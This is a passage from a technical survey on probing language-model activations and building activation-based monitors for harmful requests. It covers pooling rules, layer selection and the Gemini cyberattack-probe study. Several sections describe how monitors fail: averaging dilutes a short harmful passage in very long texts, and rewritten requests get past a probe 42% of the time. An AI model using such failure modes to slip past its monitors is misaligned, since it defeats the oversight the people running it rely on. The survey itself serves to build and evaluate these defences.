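| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

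The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. Using fewer training examples and a suitable L2 penalty also made it more selective. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, did not, although it was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time.

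Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe and found that the MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that the MLP combined separate signs that a word is a name and that it is plural, which ELMo itself had not combined.

In a second task, a probe had to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy. An MLP reached 92.3%, but with slightly negative selectivity. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP can be the right choice when a linear probe cannot extract all of the information.

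Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, because sentences rarely repeat and the random labels have to depend on something that does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an activation's position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation will succeed, and since early positions succeed more often, a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves this shortcut and removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a probe that detects harmful requests, one could give each topic a random label and see how easily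 the probe learns the labels.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between an activation R and a property T:

```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of the activation. A real probe can at best match the ideal observer, so its average loss in bits is at least H(T|R), apart from sampling error. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the property. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

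For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tag, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The best MLP on activations from BERT, an early transformer, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.60 bits would have underestimated this information, giving a bound of only 3.01 bits. On this view, there is no difference between a probe finding the truth of a negated sentence in the activation and working it out, because the two numbers a and n together determine the answer and so the activation contains it.

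The same framework has an awkward consequence. By the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had already discussed, activations cannot hold more information about T than the sentence S from which the model computed them:

```
I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)
```

Pimentel and colleagues add the assumption that different sentences never produce exactly the same activation. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from the activation. Since the sentence becomes something computed from R, the inequality also holds the other way round:

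```
I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R)
```

The two quantities must be equal, so BERT holds exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text, as does every other model that satisfies the assumption. A perfect probe would give the same result for all of them, so its result would tell researchers about language but not about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and recommend studying how easily the information can be extracted instead, but they do not offer a way to measure this.

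Pimentel and colleagues offer an alternative to control tasks. A control function replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word, and the researcher measures how much information this loses. With fixed fastText vectors as the control, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of H(T). The estimate was lower in the other six, including Basque and Finnish, although the activations cannot truly contain less information than the control. This shows that the probes were imperfect, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared control tasks with control functions, and Belinkov reports that the two were almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

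Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of words and tags, so choosing the most selective probe can mean choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because knowing a language involves a good deal of it. They are also unpersuaded by the errors on names ending in "s", because the MLP was more accurate overall.

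*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper indicated that the method learns little. A random label depends on the word's identity, which activations usually contain. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on both how well the probe can memorise and how easily it can recognise words in a particular layer, so selectivity is most useful for comparing different probes on the same activations.

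### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues leave undefined. They imagine a sender who has the activations and labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and they count the bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a probe can learn it from a few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

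In the online version, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and how to train it. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. With K classes and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, ..., t_S, the total length is:

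```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ (i = 1 to S−1) log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))
```

Here p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i labels assigns to the correct labels of the next block, given their activations. Encoding a label takes one bit if the probe assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 0.07 bits if the probability is 0.95.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two layers using 100 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each probe gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

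| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 11–40 | 10 labels | p = 0.80, 9.7 bits | p = 0.55, 25.9 bits |
| 41–100 | 40 labels | p = 0.95, 4.4 bits | p = 0.80, 19.3 bits |
| Total | | 24.1 bits | 55.2 bits |

Without a probe, the message would take 100 bits. Probes trained on all 100 labels might reach the same accuracy on both layers, but the property is easier to learn from layer A.

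Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the first layer of ELMo, accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, and the codes took 96 and 515 kilobits respectively. For the fixed word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for them was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe sizes and depths, accuracy on these vectors was higher for random tags in eight cases, but the code for random tags was never shorter.

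A second version, the variational code, also includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units during training. For the first ELMo layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times.

Description length depends on the type of probe and on the dataset, so two values are comparable only if they come from the same type of probe and the same dataset. It also does not distinguish the target property from a confounder. If every harmful request in a dataset contains the same phrase and no harmless request does, the description length will be very short even if the probe detects only the phrase.

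### Matching the classifier to the purpose

Both sides of the dispute are right, but about different questions. Pimentel and colleagues show that measuring the amount of information in an activation does little to show what a model has learned, because the input already contains that information. Layers and models differ in how accessible the information is, and a limited probe is appropriate for measuring that. A scientist can report a linear probe's results alongside a control task and the description length. If an MLP probe does much better than the linear one, this suggests that the activation contains the information needed to compute the property, but that it needs further processing.

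Testing probes at a single capacity can still mislead. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) recommend training probes over a range of capacities and plotting accuracy and selectivity for each. They measure an MLP's capacity by its parameter count, and control a linear probe's by penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, as a continuous substitute for its rank. If accuracy keeps rising while selectivity starts to fall, the extra accuracy may come from memorising. A claim that one layer represents a property better than another is more convincing if it holds across the whole range.

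It doesn't matter to an operator whether the model or the probe combines a and n, as long as the monitor combines them correctly. The operator should use whichever classifier makes the fewest serious errors on new traffic. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to take the best probe fits this purpose if "best" is measured on a grouped split, because a flexible probe can score well on a random split by memorising topics and templates.

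Extra capacity also requires more computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes a classifier that starts as a linear probe and can add terms for products of two activation values, then of three, and so on. The products let it represent combinations, as in the negation example, where a + n − 2an equals 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. The operator can compute only the linear part for easy inputs and add the later terms for difficult inputs or when there is more budget for safety.

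### Linear and nonlinear probes on large models

In recent comparisons on large models, MLPs have rarely been much better than linear probes. Li and Subramani probed 25 language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a linear probe fitted by ridge regression and an MLP with 64 hidden units. Both predicted inflection, such as past tense or plural, with about 90% to 100% accuracy in most languages and layers. The MLP was slightly more accurate at predicting a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", but the linear probe was more selective on both tasks.

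For base forms, selectivity was close to zero with either probe. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy in early layers mainly to surface correlations. The control may also be too similar to this task. A word's form nearly always determines its base form, so a probe can solve the task, like the control, by looking up words.

Studies of truth and hallucination also mostly find little benefit from using an MLP instead of a linear probe. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and linear support vector machines classified statements most accurately, and an MLP did worse. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear probes and MLPs for detecting hallucination in three models, using text in English, Hindi and Hinglish (a mixture of the two) and activations from either the prompt or the answer. The MLP had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 18 comparisons,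 but never by more than 0.03. Its largest deficit was on Hinglish prompts with Mistral, where it had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.893 for the linear probe.

An MLP can represent any linear probe, so a loss of that size cannot be due to the MLP lacking access to the information. It must have overfit the training examples, or training must have failed to find a good solution. Extra capacity is useful only with enough examples, and an operator with a few hundred should probably start with L2 logistic regression or a difference of means.

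Even when an MLP scores higher than a linear probe, the improvement may not be evidence about the model. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looks for spatial relations in the text representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An MLP raised the score in an early layer to 0.214, but the same MLP scored 0.218 on a bag of words, which involves no model, so the improvement is not good evidence that CLIP encodes the relations there nonlinearly. A linear probe on the bag of words scored higher still, at 0.359. A nonlinear probe therefore needs a baseline with the same capacity, and the comparison should also keep the linear baseline, because a classifier with more capacity may score lower in practice.

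## Combining the tokens of a text

A monitor for harmful requests needs one score per request, but the model computes a separate activation for every token, and a request can have ten tokens or a million. Pooling combines the activations or scores of many tokens into one. Some pooling rules miss a short harmful passage in a long text, while others raise too many false alarms on long harmless texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

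### Last token, mean and maximum

Suppose a text has n tokens, x_j is the activation of token j at the chosen layer, and s_j = w·x_j + b is a linear probe's score for that token. The simplest rules are:

```
last token:  score = s_n
mean:        score = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n) / n
maximum:     score = max_j s_j
```

The last-token rule depends on the model having carried the relevant information forward to the last token. The mean gives every token the same weight, and the maximum uses only the highest-scoring token.

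Averaging a linear probe's token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, but the two can differ for an MLP because it is nonlinear. Scoring each token separately also shows which tokens raised the text's score, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to draw heatmaps of texts.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value across tokens in each dimension of the activations. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) does this before pooling again across layers. This produces a new vector whose values may come from many different tokens, and a probe then scores that vector.

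### Moving averages

An exponential moving average (EMA) updates a running score at each token. The final score is the highest value it reaches:

```
E_0 = 0
E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1)
score = max_j E_j
```

Kramár and colleagues set the moving average's α to 0.5, so each new token contributes half of the running score. They train the probe with the ordinary mean and use the moving average only when applying the probe.

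The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of T neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

```
score = max_i (s_i + s_(i+1) + ... + s_(i+T−1)) / T
```

Both rules respond to a passage in which several neighbouring tokens score high, wherever it occurs.

### Attention over tokens

McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes for high-stakes conversations appeared earlier, also tried a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more:

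```
a_j = exp(s_j / φ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / φ)
score = Σ_j a_j s_j
```

The constant φ, which they set to 5, determines how uneven the weights are. A very large φ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the maximum.

In this softmax rule, the same vector w determines both a token's score and its weight. An attention probe learns a separate vector for each, a query q for the weight and a value vector v for the score:

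```
a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k)
score = Σ_j a_j (v·x_j)
```

McKenzie and colleagues show how the two vectors can give high scores to different tokens. In one request, the word "jammer" scored high on the value vector, but the query vector gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and add up their scores. The probes in an EleutherAI blog post also add a learned position term to the query score, which lets a head favour the beginning or end of the text.

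Attention inside a transformer compares every token with every earlier one, but an attention probe compares each token only with its fixed queries. Kramár and colleagues show that a monitor can update the result as each token arrives:

```
Z_n = Z_(n−1) + exp(q·x_n)
A_n = A_(n−1) + (exp(q·x_n) / Z_n) (v·x_n − A_(n−1))
```

Here A_n is the head's score after n tokens and Z_n is the sum of the unnormalised weights so far. The monitor stores these two numbers per head and can discard the activations.

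### How text length changes the score

Suppose a text contains a passage of 20 harmful tokens that each score +4, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 40 tokens, the mean is (20 × 4 − 20) / 40 = 1.5. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it is (20 × 4 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.9. With a threshold of 0, the mean rule flags only the short text, although both contain the same harmful passage. The maximum score is 4 in both texts, so a rule that uses the maximum flags both.

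The table extends the example to a million tokens and adds a harmless text of 1,000 tokens in which one stray token scores +4. The rolling mean uses windows of ten tokens. For the attention probe, q·x_j is 3 for the tokens that score +4 and 0 for the rest, so each high-scoring token gets about 20 times the weight of a token from the rest.

| Rule | Harmful, 40 tokens | Harmful, 1,000 tokens | Harmful, 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
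|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Rolling mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

Attention gives the right answer on the text of 1,000 tokens but not on the longest one. For the longest text's score to reach 0, each harmful token would need about 12,500 times the weight of a harmless one, which requires a difference of 9.4 in q·x_j. Training only on short texts does little to push a probe toward such a large difference, because even equal weights give the right answer on 40 tokens.

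The last-token rule does not fit into the table because its result depends on what information the model has carried forward to the last token. If the harmful passage comes at the start and the last token scores −1 like the other harmless tokens, the rule misses the passage regardless of the text's length.

### The price of the maximum

To stop attention from diluting short passages, Kramár and colleagues designed a rule called MultiMax. It replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

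```
score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)
```

Here y_j is the output of a small MLP applied to x_j, and v_h is the value vector of head h. The length of the text can't dilute a harmful passage, but each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, and the tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
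```

If p is 1 in 100,000, the rule flags about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 99.995% of those with a million. To keep the rate at 1% for a million tokens, p would have to be about 1 in 100 million. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the rate rises more slowly with length, but adding tokens can never lower the maximum score.

Rolling attention is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of w tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, this is:

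```
m_t = Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j     (both sums over j = t−w+1 to t)
score = max_t m_t
```

Tokens outside the window cannot lower the passage's score, and a stray token causes a false alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours. By default, Kramár and colleagues use ten heads and windows of ten tokens.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 texts, nearly all of them short. They tested the probes on nine kinds of text, each chosen to differ from the training data. These included ordinary requests, harmless questions about security, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

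The long test texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by adding code from public repositories to a harmful or harmless request. The request came at the start, at the end or, for some attacks, just before the last repository.

They combined the error rates into a weighted average. A missed attack has a weight of 5, a false alarm on a harmless security question 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how costly it is to flag ordinary users. For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, which contained no long texts, and then applied it to all the test data. The table shows some of the results:

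| Classifier | Long harmless texts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.50% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
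| Mean, linear | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| EMA, linear | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

As in the example, the mean and plain attention miss most long attacks, while the EMA and MultiMax catch nearly all of them but flag many harmless texts. Rolling attention keeps both kinds of error low. Plain attention may have failed partly because of its threshold. It flagged no long harmless texts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more attacks.

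Training on long texts also solves the problem, and it gave the attention probe a lower weighted error than any probe trained only on short texts. But the activations of long texts do not fit in the memory of the training chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax. The final variant uses both the highest and the lowest value across the text. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. Because the search scored candidate designs partly on long texts, this result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short texts than the rolling attention result.

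Adaptive attacks, in which an attacker rewrites a request to get it past the monitor, remain unsolved. The selected probe missed 42% of rewritten requests, and Flash missed 21%.

#### Random seeds

Training a nonlinear probe starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained every type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3. The type of probe mattered more, since at the median seed the best type had an error of 2.5% and the linear mean probe had 6.4%.

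For many types, the seed that did best on the test data was much better than the one chosen on the validation data. More varied validation data might therefore allow a better choice. Averaging several probes takes less work, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this with three seeds for its attention probe.

To compare probe types, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the seeds and picked the best seed each time. Rolling attention beat plain attention in more than 99.6% of the resamples but beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%, so the evidence supports a group of designs rather than a single best one.

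The comparison with linear probes may be less fair. On 12 public datasets, the team's own linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, against about 0.95 for logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. The same problem may have weakened the linear mean probe in the cyberattack tests, although better training would not remove the dilution from averaging over a text of 900,000 tokens.

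#### Comparison with language models

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax had a weighted error of 2.50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 2.04% and 2.21%, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worse, at 3.71%. These results do not support their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models they tested.

An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, two versions of rolling attention did have the lowest errors, at 0.87% and 0.88%. But the probe named in the claim had an error of 0.95%, slightly above Pro's 0.94%.

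The weighted errors also can't have been calculated as described, because applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives different figures, about 3.1% for Flash and 3.6% for the probe. Flash has the lower error either way. The study's more modest claim, that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost, is much better supported.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

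An operator can also combine the two in a cascade, where a probe scores every request and a language model checks only the uncertain ones. The simplest version has two thresholds:

```
score ≤ t_0:          treat as harmless
t_0 < score < t_1:    ask the language model
score ≥ t_1:          treat as harmful
```

A probe and a language model can be more accurate together than either is alone because they make different mistakes. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, while Flash missed 6.1%. But the probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 13.5%.

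Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in cost, because the error bars are wide and they chose the best operating point using the test data, which slightly favours the cascade.

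McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit with probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They sent the conversations whose scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its score with the probe's. Adding a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters improved the result, even though that model alone did worse than the probe. The cascade performed almost as well as their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with much less computation. Their attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate run of Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion.

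McKenzie and colleagues' probe was not accurate enough to block users by itself. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. They suggest that the probe could serve as a first filter at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more cases. Whether that is affordable depends on the volume of traffic and the cost of the second check.

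### When simpler rules are enough

Rolling attention is meant for cases where training and deployment texts differ greatly in length, and it has little advantage otherwise. On the 12 public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same sources, Kramár and colleagues found that plain attention ranked at or near the top and slightly outperformed the rolling versions.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on texts of up to about 200 words and tested them on conversations of up to 4,000 tokens. Combining tokens by attention, softmax weighting or the mean worked best, with small differences between the three, and using the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on context from the whole text. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best rules on one medical dataset, perhaps because particular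 words indicated the stakes there. The mean did best when there was little training data.

Even in short texts, though, harmless content can lower a probe's score for a harmful request. Their attention probe scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. A single word could also cause a false alarm. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency".

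EleutherAI's results are more mixed. On one collection of classification tasks, the mean beat the last token, and attention with eight heads mostly beat the mean. Single-head attention was sometimes better than the mean and sometimes worse. On a second collection, the last token beat the mean, and eight-head attention was not clearly better than the last token. An attention probe with a strong enough position term can reproduce the last-token rule exactly, so training or overfitting must explain why attention did not do better. Mean probes also improved when EleutherAI trained them with a different optimiser from the one it used for attention. A comparison that trains every probe with settings suited to attention can therefore exaggerate the benefit of learned pooling.

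Outside the Gemini study, the best evidence for learned pooling comes from models that process images as well as text. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether such a model would answer a question correctly. Pooling the tokens with attention worked better than using only the last token in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. In one of those 12, it raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.841. The gain almost disappeared when captions replaced the images.

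Plain averaging did much worse in that setting. At the layer where the last-token probe did best, the AUROC was 0.820 for the last token and 0.729 for the mean of all tokens. On the three datasets where Zeng and colleagues tried it, an MLP on the last token did about as well as attention, but with far more parameters.

In other 2026 studies, learned or maximum pooling did worse than simpler rules:

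- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction on last-token activations and then took the maximum score over all tokens. The maximum was worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. Since the direction came from last tokens, this shows that it did not transfer to other tokens, and a direction fitted on all tokens might do better.
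- *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) classified errors in programs with a linear layer on top of an encoder. The maximum beat both the mean and learned attention on all five seeds, though only by about 0.01 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
- *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that attention probes classified more accurately than mean probes. But when the researchers added the probes' directions to the model's activations to change its behaviour, the mean probes worked better than attention probes trained without regularisation.

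A rule can also rank texts well and still produce misleading probabilities. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, predicted whether a model's forecasts of real events would turn out to be correct. Their attention probes separated good forecasts from bad ones well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance pooling ranked the forecasts about equally well, and its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. It uses the matrix:

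```
C = (1/n) (XL)ᵀ(XR)
```

In covariance pooling, each row of X is one token's activation, and the learned matrices L and R reduce each activation to a few features. C records which features tend to be large in the same tokens, which a mean does not preserve. The best method varied by model. Covariance pooling had the highest AUROC for GLM-4.7-Flash (0.790), while the researchers chose an attention probe for GLM-4.5-Air (0.783).

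### Label imbalance

Attention is also harder to train when one class is much rarer than the other, because the probe has to learn where to look as well as what to look for. The gradient of the score with respect to the query is:

```
Σ_j a_j (v·x_j − score) x_j
```

On a positive example, training moves the query towards tokens that score above the weighted average, which are likely to contain the evidence. On a negative example, it moves the query towards those that score below it. Suppose 30 of 600 training texts are positive. Training can remove most of the loss by giving nearly every text a low score, and only 30 texts train the query to pick out harmful passages. The mean has no weights to learn, so it avoids this part of the problem.

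Giving each positive text 19 times the weight of a negative one in the loss makes both classes count equally, but the query is still trained on only 30 positive texts and may learn to respond to a topic or phrase they share.

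## Choosing a layer or combining several

The researcher has to choose which layer's activations to use, as well as a rule for pooling the tokens. In a model with 32 layers, the probe can use any one layer or combine several.

### Sweeping the layers

The usual procedure is to train one probe per layer and keep the layer with the highest score on validation data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* fits a probe at each of 32 layers using the difference of class means, which takes little compute. It scores each layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, training on four fifths of the examples and testing on the remaining fifth in rotation, with paired examples kept in the same fold. It then selects the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

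The layer that performs best in a sweep can depend on the type of probe used. A layer where the class means are far apart suits a mean-difference probe, but an attention probe might do better at another layer. Sweeping with the type of probe that the operator will deploy is safer, if the budget allows.

Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the reported result, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 32 layers have the same true AUROC and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will then be about 0.02 above the true AUROC on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is often smaller.

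*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this inflation in models of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain, across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting weights. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers picked it on the test data.

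The intermediate layer kept its advantage in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, but a copy of that model with random weights had a similar curve across its layers. That peak therefore came from the model's architecture and not from anything it had learned.

Retraining probes on the best candidate layers with new random seeds makes the choice of layer less noisy. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) first sweeps all layers with one seed. It then keeps the top four from the first 80% of the model's depth, plus the overall best, and trains probes on each with seven new seeds. The top three layers differed by less than 0.015 on its correlation measure, so the exact choice among them hardly mattered. The chosen layer still scored lower on a separate test split in nine of 12 models, by up to 14%.

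### Why the peak is often in the middle

In the early layers, attention has had few chances to bring in information from other tokens. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrid models and traced where this information arrives. These models alternate full-attention layers, where each token can use information from all earlier tokens, with layers that need less computation because they use only a recent window or a compressed summary of the past.

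In one study, researchers hid a piece of information in a long text and asked the model about it. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the activation at the question's last token to predict that information. Accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers in the middle of the model, while the layers between them, which use less compute, added little or lowered it. In a model with full attention throughout, accuracy rose steadily across the middle layers. A layer number that works well in one model may therefore work poorly in one with a different architecture.

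Probe accuracy may decline after the peak because activations near the end of the network have to suit the model's output, which makes other properties less accessible. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50 improved almost up to the last block, but they predicted the same image classes that the network had learned to output.

Researchers first attributed this decline to training on next-token prediction. But *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same pattern appears in models trained in other ways. In the paper's experiments with image transformers, the main cause was a mismatch between the images used to train the model and those used for the probe. Activations inside the MLP step gave better results than the usual layer output when the mismatch was large, and the normalised output of the attention step was best when it was small.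 A sweep over layer outputs alone can therefore miss the best place to probe, at least in image models.

### The best layer under distribution shift

Probes on most layers can perform equally well on data that resemble the training set and still differ greatly on other data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this with probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty. Under distribution shift, performance dropped much more in the early and final layers than in the middle layers, and the gap widened as the shift increased.

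A sweep on ordinary validation data can end in a near tie between a middle layer and a late one, such as an AUROC of 0.981 at layer 16 and 0.984 at layer 30. On held-out topics, layer 16 might score 0.93 and layer 30 only 0.85, but a researcher who sees only the validation scores will choose layer 30. To avoid this, the researcher can run the sweep on grouped splits and pick the layer with the best average on the held-out groups. Without such groups, a middle layer is the safer choice in a near tie.

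The last layer is a common baseline, but an improvement over a last-layer probe may only show that the last layer was a bad choice.

### Averaging and voting

A researcher who does not want to rely on one layer can train a separate probe on each and combine their outputs. If p_l is the probability from the probe at layer l, three simple rules are:

```
average:         score = (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_L) / L
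majority vote:   score = share of layers with p_l > 0.5
most confident:  score = the p_l that is furthest from 0.5
```

If probes on three layers assign an example probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, a majority vote classifies it as negative because two of the probabilities are below 0.5. Averaging them gives 0.60 and using the most confident layer gives 0.95, so both classify it as positive.

Averaging helps when the layers make different mistakes. If the error at each layer has variance σ² and the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the error of an average over K layers has variance:

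```
σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)
```

With six layers, the standard deviation of the error falls by 24% if ρ = 0.5, but by only 4% if ρ = 0.9. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated. A few layers spaced far apart may therefore be nearly as useful as all of them.

### Concatenation

Concatenation joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it. For a linear probe, this amounts to a separate weight vector for each layer:

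```
score = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + ... + w_L·h_L + b
```

Averaging the raw scores of separate linear probes gives a formula of the same form, but concatenation trains all the weight vectors together, so the probe can use differences between layers. For instance, if w_2 = −w_1, the first two terms depend only on h_1 − h_2, which is the negative of what layer 2 added to the residual stream.

If a linear probe takes the joined activations of 28 layers as input, with 3,072 numbers per activation, it has 86,016 weights, 28 times as many as a probe on a single layer. The extra weights make overfitting more likely, so researchers often reduce the activations to shorter vectors before joining them.

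### One learned weight per layer

The developers of ELMo combined its layers with far fewer parameters. They gave each layer a single learned number, a_l, and used softmax to turn these numbers into weights:

```
s_l = exp(a_l) / Σ_k exp(a_k)
h_mix = γ Σ_l s_l h_l
```

The constant γ is a learned scale. Training adjusts the weights together with the classifier applied to h_mix, and afterwards the weights are the same for every input. This method is called scalar mixing. Tenney and colleagues also used it in edge probing, a set of tests in which a probe labels a span of words or the relation between two spans.

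They summarised the weights for each task by their centre of gravity:

```
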